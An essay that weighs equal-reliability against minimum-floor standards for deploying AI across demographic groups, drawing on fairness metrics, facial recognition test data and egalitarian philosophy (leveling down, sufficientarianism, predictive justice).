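# Should AI deployment standards require equal reliability across groups, or only a minimum for each?

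## What does each standard demand?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system rarely works equally well for everyone who depends on it. Speech recognition mishears some accents more often than others, and software that reads X-rays misses more disease in some patients than in others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of how developers and outsiders test AI, calls this disparate performance, meaning systematically unequal results across parts of the population. A deployment standard, which is a test that a system must pass before anyone may release or use it, can address this in two ways. An equality standard limits the difference in reliability between groups, and in its strict form allows none. A floor sets a minimum level of reliability that the system must reach for every group, however well it works for the others.

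The choice comes from political philosophy. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness should give everyone an equal chance of some benefit or "minimise the harms to the least advantaged". Computer scientists had mostly settled on equality by then, often without arguing for it. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), the field's measures of group fairness all aim to equalise some property between groups.

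British detectives can search for a face from CCTV footage in the Police National Database, which holds photos taken on arrest. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the country's measurement institute, tested the software used for these searches, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Some searches return a match for a person who is not in the database. At one of the looser settings, this happened for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A trained operator checks the results, so a false match does not lead directly to an arrest, but Asian subjects were falsely matched a hundred times as often as white subjects. The gap was avoidable. The government has picked a replacement from Idemia, and the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial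 recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that it has settings with high search accuracy and no significant demographic variation.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability means how often a system does its task correctly for a given group, on a stated measure. The measure matters because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a screening program examines 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a disease. It flags 240 people, including 160 who have the disease and 80 who do not. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 160 out of 240, or 67%. Its false positive rate, the share of people without the disease whom it flags, is 80 out of 800, or 10%. Its accuracy, the share of all people it classifies correctly, is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%, counting the 160 sick people it flagged and the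 720 healthy people it did not.

Recall matters to patients who have the disease, the false positive rate to healthy patients, and precision to a doctor with a list of flagged patients.

Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and these can also be judged on calibration, which is the match between predicted chances and real frequencies. If the program is calibrated, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of disease turn out to have it. Calibration within groups requires this in every group separately. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), which sets out most of these measures in one framework, also describes a weaker condition, under which a score of 30% must mean the same chance of disease in each group, even if that chance is not 30%.

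### Where the gaps come from

Scarce data is the usual explanation for a group's poor results. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested an X-ray model on three large collections of images, and the model did worst on patients under 40 in all three. Its F1 score for them, which combines precision and recall, was lower where they made up a smaller share of the images: 0.62 at 32%, 0.44 at 19% and 0.34 at 6%.

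That pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the cause, because F1 also drops when a disease is rarer, as many chest diseases presumably are among the young. An experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause. Researchers trained models on data from which they had removed more and more of the disadvantaged group. The fairness measure, which compares recall between groups, stayed roughly constant, and disparity grew by a statistically significant amount in only two datasets. So a group's small share of the training data may matter less than people tend to assume, at least for fairly simple models like these.

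Mislabelled records can do more damage. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled a random quarter of one group's positive medical images as negative, to imitate underdiagnosis. When the model could not easily tell a patient's group from the image, they found no significant harm, because the correct rule it had learned from everyone else mostly made up for the wrong labels. When it could easily tell, performance fell for the mislabelled group and mostly held up for the other.

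Some gaps will remain however good the data is, because the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition in question, often differs between groups. If the screening program above is used on a second population of 1,000 people, of whom only 50 have the disease, with the same 80% recall and 10% false positive rate, it finds 40 true cases and raises 95 false alarms. Its precision is then 30%, compared with 67% in the first population.

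The task itself can also differ between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) treats in detail the case where two groups have the disease equally often but one tends to have it in a milder form. If mild disease is harder to see, the program's recall will be lower for that group even if the training data represented both groups perfectly. A gap in reliability is therefore weak evidence about its cause, but a developer who has to close the gap needs to know whether to collect data, clean up labels or build a different test.

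### The rules as formulas

A lot of research doesn't set any rule for judging reliability across groups. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on speech systems, found that the most common practice is to list each group's error rate and go no further. Those rates can inform a decision, but a standard has to determine whether they are acceptable.

Write $r_g$ for the reliability of group $g$, on a scale where higher is better (a false positive rate of 10% goes in as 90%), and $w_g$ for the group's share of users. The candidate rules are then:

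- Strict equality: $r_g = r_h$ for every pair of groups $g$ and $h$.
- A gap limit: $\max_g r_g - \min_g r_g \le d$, so the best-served and worst-served groups may differ by at most $d$.
- A floor: $r_g \ge t$ for every group.
- Maximin: of the systems available, choose the one with the largest $\min_g r_g$.
- The population average: of the systems available, choose the one with the largest $\sum_g w_g r_g$.

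Strict equality is a gap limit with $d$ set to zero. Philosophers call the view underlying the floor sufficientarianism, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls the technical version a minimum rate constraint. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) cautions that asking for a floor does not specify which measure has to clear it. The measure could be recall or the selection rate (the share of a group that gets the favourable decision), and the same system can pass on one and fail on the other. An equality standard also needs a specified measure.

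A gap limit caps the difference in reliability between groups, while a floor sets a minimum for each group, so a model can meet one standard and fail the other. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) provides an extreme example. It tested eight vision-language models, which are AI models that answer questions about images, by showing them photographs of faces and asking things that a face cannot reveal, such as whether the person was more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. The right answer was "Cannot tell". In 99% of cases, Llama-3.2-Vision failed to give that answer, yet it had the smallest gap between demographic groups of the eight models, at 0.7 percentage points. On this measure, it would pass almost any gap limit but fail any meaningful floor.

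A system can also meet the minimum for every group but have too large a gap between groups. For example, a system that scores 99% for one group and 85% for another meets a minimum of 85% but exceeds a gap limit of ten points.

Public health statisticians faced the same choice earlier. Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, a guide from the US National Center for Health Statistics, point out that the size of a disparity depends on the reference point. In 2000 the infant mortality rate was 4.9 per 1,000 births for Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, the lowest of five groups, and 13.6 for non-Hispanic Black mothers. If the lowest rate is the reference point, Asian or Pacific Islander mothers have no disparity by definition, but every group, including theirs, missed the national target of 4.5, which works like a minimum standard.

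Both kinds of standard get harder to pass when testers divide people into smaller groups. A group's reliability is an average over its members, so if a tester splits the group in two, one part will do at least as badly as the whole. Splitting groups therefore never raises the lowest group's reliability or narrows the gap between the highest and lowest. In the police tests, false matches were particularly high for Black women, which a breakdown by race alone would have obscured.

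### Four candidate models

In this example for comparing the rules, group X is 80% of a system's users and group Y is 20%. The developer can release one of four candidate models. The table gives the share of tasks each model does correctly for each group.

| Model | X | Y | Average | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 84% | 93.6% | 12 |
| 2 | 93% | 87% | 91.8% | 6 |
| 3 | 90% | 88% | 89.6% | 2 |
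| 4 | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0 |

A developer who maximizes the population average would choose model 1. A floor of 85% rules out model 1, because group Y gets only 84%, but allows the other three. Choosing the best average among those gives model 2. Maximin requires model 3, whose worst-served group gets 88%, the highest minimum of the four. Strict equality allows only model 4.

Model 4 wins even though it is worse for both X and Y than models 2 and 3. Economists would call it Pareto-worse than both models, meaning worse for at least one group and better for none. Philosophers debate whether equality could justify such a loss when they discuss the leveling-down objection. Model 4 is not Pareto-worse than model 1, though. Y gets two points more from it, while X gets ten points less.

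Suppose 1,000 users, 800 from X and 200 from Y, each bring one task. Model 1 makes 64 errors, 32 in each group, so a fifth of the users bear half of the errors. Model 2 makes 56 errors for X and 26 for Y. Moving from model 1 to model 2 means 6 fewer errors for Y and 24 more for X. Moving on to model 3 means another 24 errors for X and only 2 fewer for Y. Maximin still ranks model 3 above model 2, and would do so even if X lost more, as long as X did not become the worst-served group. Average reliability falls with both moves, because with these group sizes a one-point loss for X cancels a four-point gain for Y.

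The results of the floor and the gap limit depend on the number chosen. With a floor of 84%, model 1 passes again and has the best average of the models that pass. At 88% only model 3 passes, and at 90% none do, so the developer may not release any of them. A gap limit never rules out every model here, because model 4 passes however small $d$ becomes, and would still pass if it scored 50% for both groups. With $d$ at five points, models 3 and 4 pass and model 3 has the better average, so a gap limit can also lead to a sensible choice, depending on which other models are available.

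### Passing a test and training toward a goal

An inspector can apply a gap limit or a floor to a single system by measuring each $r_g$, comparing it with $d$ or $t$, and admitting or rejecting the system. Maximin and the population average instead rank systems against each other. Under the formal version in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, a decision rule satisfies maximin only if no other possible rule would do better for the worst-off group. A test report can't establish this, because an inspector would have to know about every system that the developer could have built. A regulator can, however, require a developer to compare the candidates it has, as in the table above.

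Maximin is much more at home as an objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, give a typical formulation. They want the highest worst-group accuracy, $\min_g \text{acc}_g$. Training can't pursue accuracy directly, because it proceeds by small adjustments and accuracy moves in jumps, each answer being either right or wrong. So they substitute a loss, a smooth measure of how far off the model's answers are, and look for the model that minimises

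$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_g \lambda_g L_g$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$ and the weights $\lambda_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The maximum puts all the weight on whichever group has the highest loss. In practice the algorithm shifts the weights gradually, so that training keeps turning its effort toward the groups that the model currently serves worst.

A model trained this way can still fail a minimum standard if the task is hard or the data is poor, and a model trained without the method can pass. The developer uses the objective to train the model, while whoever decides whether to release it applies the standard.

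Developers train toward the tests they expect to face, so the choice of standard affects how they train. If a standard limits the gap in reliability between groups, any change that narrows the gap counts as progress, even one that only makes the system less reliable for the better-served group. Under a minimum standard, as *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* observes, a developer gains nothing by lowering reliability for a group that already meets the minimum.

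### Ratios of successes and ratios of errors

The gap limit above subtracts one group's reliability from another's, but many tests use the ratio instead. The best known is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators wrote for hiring. Under its text, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Programmers have since applied this threshold to AI. The software package described in *fairmodels* (2021) uses it by default for every measure it computes, accepting ratios between groups from 0.8 to 1.25.

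When a standard compares groups by ratio, the result can depend on whether it uses success rates or error rates. Model 1 is right 84% of the time for Y and 96% of the time for X, so Y's success rate is 87.5% of X's, which comfortably passes the four-fifths test. But the model is wrong 16% of the time for Y and 4% of the time for X, so Y's error rate is four times X's, which fails the test badly.

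| Model | Y's success rate as a share of X's | Y's error rate as a multiple of X's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 93.5% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 97.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.0 |

All four models fall inside the 0.8 to 1.25 band when success rates are compared, but only models 3 and 4 do when error rates are compared. The difference between the two measures is larger in the police searches. For people not in the database, the software correctly returned nothing 99.96% of the time for white subjects and 94.5% of the time for Black subjects, a ratio of 0.945. The false match rate was about 137 times as high for Black subjects as for white subjects.

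The two ratios can also move in opposite directions over time. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the example of an exam that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. If the pass mark is lowered until only 5% of the first group fail, about 13% of the second group will fail, assuming scores follow the usual bell curve. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09. Keppel and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on mammograms for non-Hispanic white and Hispanic women. Between 1990 and 1998, the relative difference between the two groups in having had a recent mammogram shrank from 16.6% to 13.0%, while the relative difference in not having had one grew from 13.7% to 19.6%. The absolute difference rose only slightly, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

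*Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) argues for measuring gaps between groups as ratios rather than differences because a ratio does not depend on scale: a model that does half as well for the worst group as for the best gets the same score whatever its overall performance. This argument has some force when errors are rare. Khazaie and colleagues found one model that gave adverse answers on healthcare questions for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, a gap of only 0.8 points, though the second rate is nine times the first. However, the ratio can be calculated only after choosing whether to count successes or failures, and the paper's argument does not help with that choice. Keppel and colleagues advise measuring disparities in both absolute and relative terms, and counting adverse events when making relative comparisons across different indicators. Scanlan objects that this settles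 the matter by convention, since the same forces produce both the favourable rate and the adverse one.

A floor is the same whether it is stated in successes or errors, because at least 85% right means at most 15% wrong. The same is true of maximin and of a limit on the difference between the groups' rates. A standard based on a ratio must specify whether it compares success rates or error rates, and each choice has its own flaw. A ratio of success rates can be too lenient. If X gets 99%, requiring Y to reach four-fifths of X's success rate allows Y to get only 79.2%. A ratio of error rates can be too strict. If the developer improves model 1 until X gets 99.5% and Y gets 97%, Y's error rate falls from 16% to 3%, but X's falls from 4% to 0.5%, so the ratio rises from four to six. A standard that capped the ratio at five would have accepted the old model but would reject the better one.

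## Is equality worth having when it makes nobody better off?

Strict equality requires choosing model 4 from the four candidates above, although models 2 and 3 each serve both X and Y better. Some philosophers think there is a reason in favor of such a loss, even though it looks like a mistake, but they disagree about what the reason is. Only some of the reasons they give support a limit on gaps in reliability.

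### The leveling-down objection

The modern debate starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995), which separated two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. Telic egalitarians believe that inequality in itself makes an outcome worse. Deontic egalitarians object to how somebody has treated people. They think justice or fairness sometimes requires equal shares, whether or not that makes the outcome better.

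Suppose wind scatters food unequally just as someone is about to hand out equal shares. A telic egalitarian has a reason to gather it up and start again because, on this view, the cause of an inequality doesn't affect how bad it is. A deontic egalitarian may see nothing to correct, since nobody distributed the food that way. Gaps in software's reliability are mostly different because somebody chose the training data and decided to release the model, so even a narrow deontic view can apply to them.

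The leveling-down objection is an argument against the telic view:

1. It is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance makes the outcome better in at least one way, however it disappears.
3. An inequality can disappear because the better-off lose what they had, while nobody gains.
4. So a change that hurts some people and helps nobody can make the outcome better in one way.
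5. But such a change is not better in any way.
6. So inequality is not bad in itself.

In Parfit's example, if it is bad in itself that some people can see and others cannot, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even though it would do nothing for the blind. He also imagined a world in which everyone is born a twin and one twin is always blind. There he was inclined to accept a policy of giving the blind twin one of the other's eyes, which, unlike blinding the sighted, would make somebody better off.

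The fifth step claims more than it may seem to. Almost all egalitarians agree that blinding people would be wrong, because they also care about how well people's lives go. To refute them, a critic has to show that nothing about the result would be good. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

Egalitarians differ in how much weight they give to equality, and the difference matters for deployment standards. The egalitarians Parfit called Moderates think that when an inequality is worse for nobody, the extra benefits always outweigh it. They prefer a world with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100. They may still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, because in the unequal world half the people lose 30 so that the others can gain 100. Strong egalitarians will sometimes choose a more equal outcome even when it is worse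 for everyone.

If we treat percentage points of reliability as a measure of benefit, a Moderate egalitarian would regret the six-point gap in model 2 but still choose model 2 over model 4, because both groups do better with it. So among people who think inequality is bad in itself, only Strong egalitarians, who are few, could endorse a rule that forces a developer to release model 4.

### Can something be bad if it is bad for nobody?

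Many people see a general principle behind the fifth step. Parfit called it the Person-affecting Claim, which holds that an outcome that is worse for nobody cannot be worse in any way. The American philosopher Larry Temkin, the best-known defender of the telic view, calls a closely related principle the Slogan. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he treats a view of this kind as central to the objection.

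An egalitarian could accept the principle and reply that inequality is worse for the people at the bottom. Parfit rejected this. A patient whose tumour the software misses is worse off than if it had found the tumour, but she is no worse off because it found a stranger's. The economist and philosopher John Broome takes a wider view of well-being, on which suffering an unfairness is itself bad for a person. If Broome is right, leveling down benefits someone in one respect, and the objection fails. Temkin thinks this stretches the idea of well-being too far, and attacks the principle instead.

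*Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) gives a counterexample to the claim that an outcome can be worse in some way only if it is worse for someone. Suppose that sinners end up with better lives than saints, and that the saints would be just as well off if the sinners got what they deserved. Most people judge that something is wrong with this outcome, even though it is worse for nobody.

Critics can make an exception for desert and keep the rest of the principle, as the philosopher Roger Crisp did. Temkin replies that it would be odd if desert were the only value of this kind. He thinks comparative fairness is another. On this view, it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He imagines that a few people stumble on berries that make them immortal. Everyone else dies just as they would have anyway, so the berries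 hurt nobody, but Temkin thinks a dying child who protests that it isn't fair has a point. He also accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he doesn't think anybody should blind the rest.

I find it hard to see how a critic can hold on to the Person-affecting Claim in its general form after the saints.

That does not refute the leveling-down objection, though. Parfit found the principle less convincing than the objection, so someone can give up the principle and still see nothing good in the blinding case. Temkin has shown that equality could have value when it benefits nobody, but whether it does depends on people's reactions to cases like the berries, and those reactions differ. His pluralism also gives a regulator little guidance, because it includes no method for weighing fairness against reliability.

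### Equality that counts only when somebody gains

Holtug (2007), in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism*, argues that conditional egalitarianism does not give egalitarians a plausible way to avoid the embarrassing cases where equality benefits nobody. Under this compromise, equality has value of its own, but only if it benefits at least one person, which seems to exclude those cases by definition.

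A small calculation brings out one difficulty. Take two groups of equal size and three systems:

| System | X | Y | Sum | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 84% | 180 | 12 |
| B | 83% | 87% | 170 | 4 |
| C | 84% | 84% | 168 | 0 |

Suppose a conditional egalitarian values narrowing the gap by one point as much as raising the sum by 1.5 points, provided that some group gains from the change. Moving from A to B lowers the sum by 10 points and narrows the gap by 8, which is worth 12. Y gains, so the condition holds and B is better than A. Moving from B to C lowers the sum by 2 points and narrows the gap by 4, which is worth 6. X gains, so C is better than B. But moving straight from A to C helps nobody, so the narrower gap doesn't count, and C is worse than A because X loses 12 points. The rankings are therefore circular, and two approved steps lead to the result that the condition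 was meant to rule out.

The circle disappears if narrowing the gap by one point is worth less than raising the sum by one point. But anyone who gives equality so little weight would choose A over C even without the condition.

### Stigma and power

The political philosopher Martin O'Neill thinks the telic view makes equality look like a matter of arithmetic. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008), he argues that inequality is bad because of its effects on how people live together. It marks some people as inferior, gives others power over them, weakens their self-respect, encourages servility and damages fellow feeling. Philosophers often call these ideas relational equality, because what matters is whether people relate to one another as equals.

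O'Neill accepts leveling down in some cases. He compares a society where half the people are at 100 and half at 150 with one where everyone is at 99. If the richer society is full of domination and servility, he thinks the poorer one is in one way preferable, and might be preferable overall. But two populations that have never heard of each other cannot dominate or humiliate each other, so he sees no egalitarian objection to inequality between them. He thinks the objection gets stronger the more closely people deal with each other.

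On this view, some gaps in reliability matter much more than others. A police tool like the British one, which keeps suggesting the wrong Asian and Black faces, could plausibly mark those groups as suspects, including people it never matches, even if an operator checks the results. Domination is much harder to find in a dictation app that makes a few more mistakes with one accent, at least while people use it only for their own notes.

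But the relational argument needs evidence that a particular gap has these effects. O'Neill relies on what he calls a "deep social fact", that reducing inequality almost always improves relations of this kind. He has in mind large inequalities in people's circumstances, and it would be a leap to assume the same about error rates. The argument also doesn't settle what to do when leveling down is the only way to close the gap. If the police degraded their software until it falsely matched white subjects just as often, they would spread suspicion more evenly without sparing anyone who is already falsely matched. O'Neill could find something good in that and still reject it, since he too thinks equality is one value among several.

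### When people compete for the same thing

None of this is needed where a gap directly lowers the prospects of the people who have less. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift made this argument about positional goods. Brighouse (2004) explains in *More on Positional Goods* that the absolute value of these goods to the people who have them depends on where those people stand in the distribution. A degree helps in a job search partly because other applicants lack one. If the people with more of such a good lose some of it, the people with less become better off in absolute terms.

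The same reasoning applies to a hiring screen. Suppose 100 qualified people from X and 100 from Y apply to an employer with 75 interview places. The software flags some of the qualified applicants and no unqualified ones, and the employer draws 75 names at random from those flagged. The table shows how a qualified applicant's chance of an interview changes with the software's recall.

| Recall for X | Recall for Y | People flagged | Chance for X | Chance for Y |
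|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 150 | 45% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 120 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 180 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 160 | 46.9% | 28.1% |

Cutting recall for X from 90% to 60% raises the chance of a place for Y from 30% to 37.5%, although the software is no better at recognising qualified people from Y. This levels down reliability but not what applicants care about. In this simple case, applicants from Y gain as much as they would if the developer instead raised their recall to 90%, because either change gives them an equal share of the same 75 places.

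The last row is awkward for anyone who favours a floor, because it shows that a minimum level of reliability does not guarantee a minimum level of opportunity in a competition. If the developer makes the software perfect for X and leaves it unchanged for Y, Y's chance of an interview falls to 28.1%, yet the system would meet a floor of 60% recall both before and after the change.

If a hospital uses software with the same recall to screen 100 patients with tumours from each group, and can treat everyone it diagnoses, cutting recall for X from 90% to 60% means 30 more missed tumours and no benefit to Y's patients. The supply of treatment makes the difference here, not the medical setting. If the hospital had only 75 places for treatment and allotted them by lottery, the figures in the table would apply to patients too. A bank with a fixed sum to lend resembles the employer, while a bank that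 lends to everyone who qualifies is closer to the hospital that can treat everyone.

Devon Cass notes that people have used the positional argument to answer critics who prefer priority for the worst-off or a guarantee of enough for everyone. The argument is useful because people can accept it without believing that equality is good in itself. For the same reason, it does not refute the leveling-down objection. It shows that some apparent cases of leveling down are not real ones, because someone gains.

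In *Priority and Position*, Christopher Freiman argues that leveling down is a poor remedy even for goods like these, and recommends expanding their supply. With 94 interview places instead of 75, the original screen would give applicants from Y a 37.6% chance, slightly higher than under equal recall, and applicants from X would gain as well. Where an employer can do this, it is clearly the better option. But extra interviews do not create extra jobs, and a regulator that decides whether a firm may use a screen usually cannot control how many people the firm hires.

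Another of Freiman's objections is harder to answer. *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education* considers the proposal to level down the schooling of the rich so that the poor can compete for jobs. Freiman replies that if everyone has the same credentials, employers learn nothing from them, and the rich will compete by acquiring some other advantage. Similarly, a firm whose software has become bad at spotting talent in X might fall back on personal referrals, which could leave Y worse off than before. Real software that misses more qualified people also tends to let through more unqualified ones, who would take interview places from both groups. The positional argument is therefore a strong reason to limit gaps in hiring software, but a much weaker reason to do so by making the software worse.

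### Equal error rates as equal treatment

Critics have raised the leveling-down objection against equal error rates, since a developer may be able to equalise them only by choosing an algorithm that makes some groups worse off and none better off. The philosopher Sune Holm answers that the demand for equal error rates is a form of deontic egalitarianism. On this reading, a developer may equalise error rates because she believes she owes it to the groups to treat them alike, even if she doesn't believe the outcome is better.

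That is an adequate answer to the objection as Parfit stated it, because his argument concerns what makes outcomes better. O'Neill points out that a critic can restate it in terms of reasons: it is absurd to think anyone has a reason to bring about equality when doing so makes everybody worse off. A deontic egalitarian who believes in a duty to promote equal shares also faces this version. Parfit described a view that avoids it, on which people who are worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down. O'Neill considers this barely egalitarian. It would not support strict equality as a deployment standard. It would require a developer to improve the system for Y where possible, but would never require model 4.

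Holm has also defended equal error rates using Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When that is impossible, as with one kidney and two patients in equal need, the next best thing is a lottery that gives them equal chances. Holm argues that, similarly, if innocent defendants have equal claims to release, an equal false positive rate across groups gives each of them an equal chance of it.

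Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that a group's error rate is not any individual's chance of an error. Suppose that a program wrongly flags 20 of 100 innocent people in each of two groups. Most such programs always give the same output for the same input, so a false alarm was certain for 20 people in each group and impossible for the other 80, and nobody faced a 20% chance. Black women can also have worse chances even when error rates are equal for men and women and equal for Black and white people.

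Castro and Loi's objection to the argument from fair chances is a good one, but it does not affect Holm's deontic reading, since a duty to treat groups alike need not be a duty to equalise individual chances. Castro and Loi also allow that group rates might still be linked to fair chances, perhaps through the chances of a statistically average member of each group. Their objection also applies to floors, because a minimum recall of 85% for every group does not give any particular patient an 85% chance of a correct diagnosis, and nobody should defend a floor by claiming that it does.

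Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, tries to rescue the appeal to Broome by changing the test. A kidney lottery can be fair even if its result was physically determined in advance, provided that nobody lost because of whom they knew. Similarly, a program treats equal claims equally if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person's race been different. Checking this requires a model of what race affects, including inputs such as exam scores, whereas comparing error rates requires only counts. Castro's test may be closer to what people mean by fair treatment, but it doesn't support a limit on gaps in reliability because it measures something else.

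### Parity in a cancer clinic

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Frej Klem Thomsen, of the Danish National Centre for Ethics, argues that none of the usual kinds of parity matters in itself. Thomsen tests each kind on software that tells malignant tumours from benign ones. Malignant tumours are normally fatal without treatment, and the treatment has very bad side effects.

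A standard might require software to classify tumours as malignant at the same rate in majority and minority patients. If half of the majority's tumours are malignant but only a fifth of the minority's are, perfectly accurate software violates this requirement, and a developer can meet it only by making the software misdiagnose people. Requiring equal accuracy can also lead to deliberate misdiagnoses. If the software is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nothing can raise the lower figure, the developer can close the gap only by giving more majority patients wrong diagnoses, which benefits nobody.

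The remaining requirement is that each group's errors split between false alarms and missed cancers in the same proportion. Thomsen imagines a cancer that, if untreated, kills majority patients but not minority patients, and software that raises more false alarms for the majority and misses more tumours in the minority. Shifting the majority's errors towards missed tumours would even out the split, but more majority patients would die.

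Thomsen concludes that a disparity is morally bad when it causes harm, and that this explains why different kinds of parity seem to matter in different settings. Any wrong diagnosis is bad for a patient, so patients want accuracy. A prisoner seeking parole wants the software to predict that he will not reoffend, whether or not the prediction is correct, so prisoners object to a high rate of wrong predictions that they will reoffend.

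Thomsen also doubts that Temkin's kind of egalitarianism could justify a parity rule. It concerns how well people's whole lives go, whereas a parity rule applies only to the software's output. If a system worked better for a group that is worse off in most other respects, making it less reliable for that group would count as progress under a parity rule but not under Temkin's view.

The cases show that parity is not valuable in itself. They show less about whether a regulator should limit gaps, because Thomsen stipulates in the accuracy case that nothing can help the minority, and a regulator rarely knows that. A limit on gaps might lead a developer to find improvements that nobody had looked for, and Thomsen could welcome that as a way of preventing harm. Thomsen could also accept the hiring example, since applicants from Y are harmed when the software favours their competitors. Even in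 the cancer clinic, on Thomsen's account, whether a gap of 99% to 95% harms minority patients depends on why it exists and whether retraining could have reduced it.

### Avoidable shortfalls

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone also judge a model by whether its developer could have done better. They see a moral problem in the predictions themselves, apart from any decision somebody makes with them. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones, a standard they call predictive justice.

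Lazar and Stone first argue that, from medical research to camera sensors, people have built tools around the better-off and treated them as the normal case, so the tools work less well for everyone else. They think this both results from injustice and helps to keep it going, which gives developers a reason to put disadvantaged groups first. How serious the wrong is depends on its cause. They regard exam-monitoring software that fails on darker skin as a bad case, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as standard. A gap with an innocent statistical cause, such as a difference in the groups' underlying risks, is less objectionable or not objectionable at all. A state or a large technology company that uses a model also has more to answer for than a small contractor.

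Predictive justice gives a reason to object to unequal reliability, and the leveling-down objection does not apply to it. Making a system worse for the advantaged group does not bring it closer to predictive justice, because the principle concerns how much better the system could be for the disadvantaged group. However, the principle covers only some gaps. It does not cover a group that a system serves badly but that society does not otherwise disadvantage. Its main premise, that worse predictions help to sustain injustice, is also an empirical claim that may be true of some systems and not others.

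Applying it also takes judgement, since Lazar and Stone do not put a number on "disproportionate". Suppose that Y is a disadvantaged group and that the four candidates above are the only possible models. Moving from model 1 to model 2 lowers X's reliability by three points and raises Y's by three, which seems proportionate. But X has four times as many users as Y, so the move adds four errors for every one it prevents, which seems less proportionate. Reviewers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether model 1 is just, but not about model 4, which is unjust because replacing it with model 3 would make the system more reliable for both groups.

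## Is a minimum enough, and where should it be set?

The philosophical case for a floor goes back to Harry Frankfurt, who argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether they have the same. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* retells one of his examples, in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. Everyone dies if the units are split equally, because each person gets only four, while giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

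Frankfurt used "enough" to mean more than survival. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012) quotes a passage explaining that a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more.

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal split this view, sufficientarianism, into two theses. The positive thesis holds that it matters that people live above a threshold. The negative thesis holds that once they do, further requirements such as equality don't matter. According to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

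Justifying a floor requires only the positive thesis, that it is bad for any group to fall below it. A regulator can require 85% reliability for every group on that basis and still limit the gap between groups that pass. A regulator who wants only a floor also needs the negative thesis, that gaps above the floor don't matter, or at least a practical reason to ignore those gaps, such as the cost of policing them.

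### Wine in Beverly Hills

Roger Crisp's Beverly Hills case is a well-known argument for the negative thesis. In the version that Crisp (2003) defends in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, ten Rich people have a well-being of 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people have 90. A gift of fine wine can raise everyone in one of the groups by two points. Crisp finds it absurd that justice would require giving the wine to the Rich because they have less. On his view, people whose lives are "sufficiently good" have no claim to priority over anyone. People below that threshold have absolute priority over people above it, except where the benefit is trivial.

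Temkin thinks the example is misleading. A film star who earns a million dollars a picture is probably no worse off than one who earns twenty million, so readers may forget that the Rich are supposed to have worse lives. He offers the case of his daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have wonderful lives, though Andrea's is slightly better in every respect through luck alone. She even finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, which thrills her each time, while Becky never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed so that Becky could find it. He feels no compassion for Becky, so he concludes that his reason must be fairness, and that fairness still matters above a threshold.

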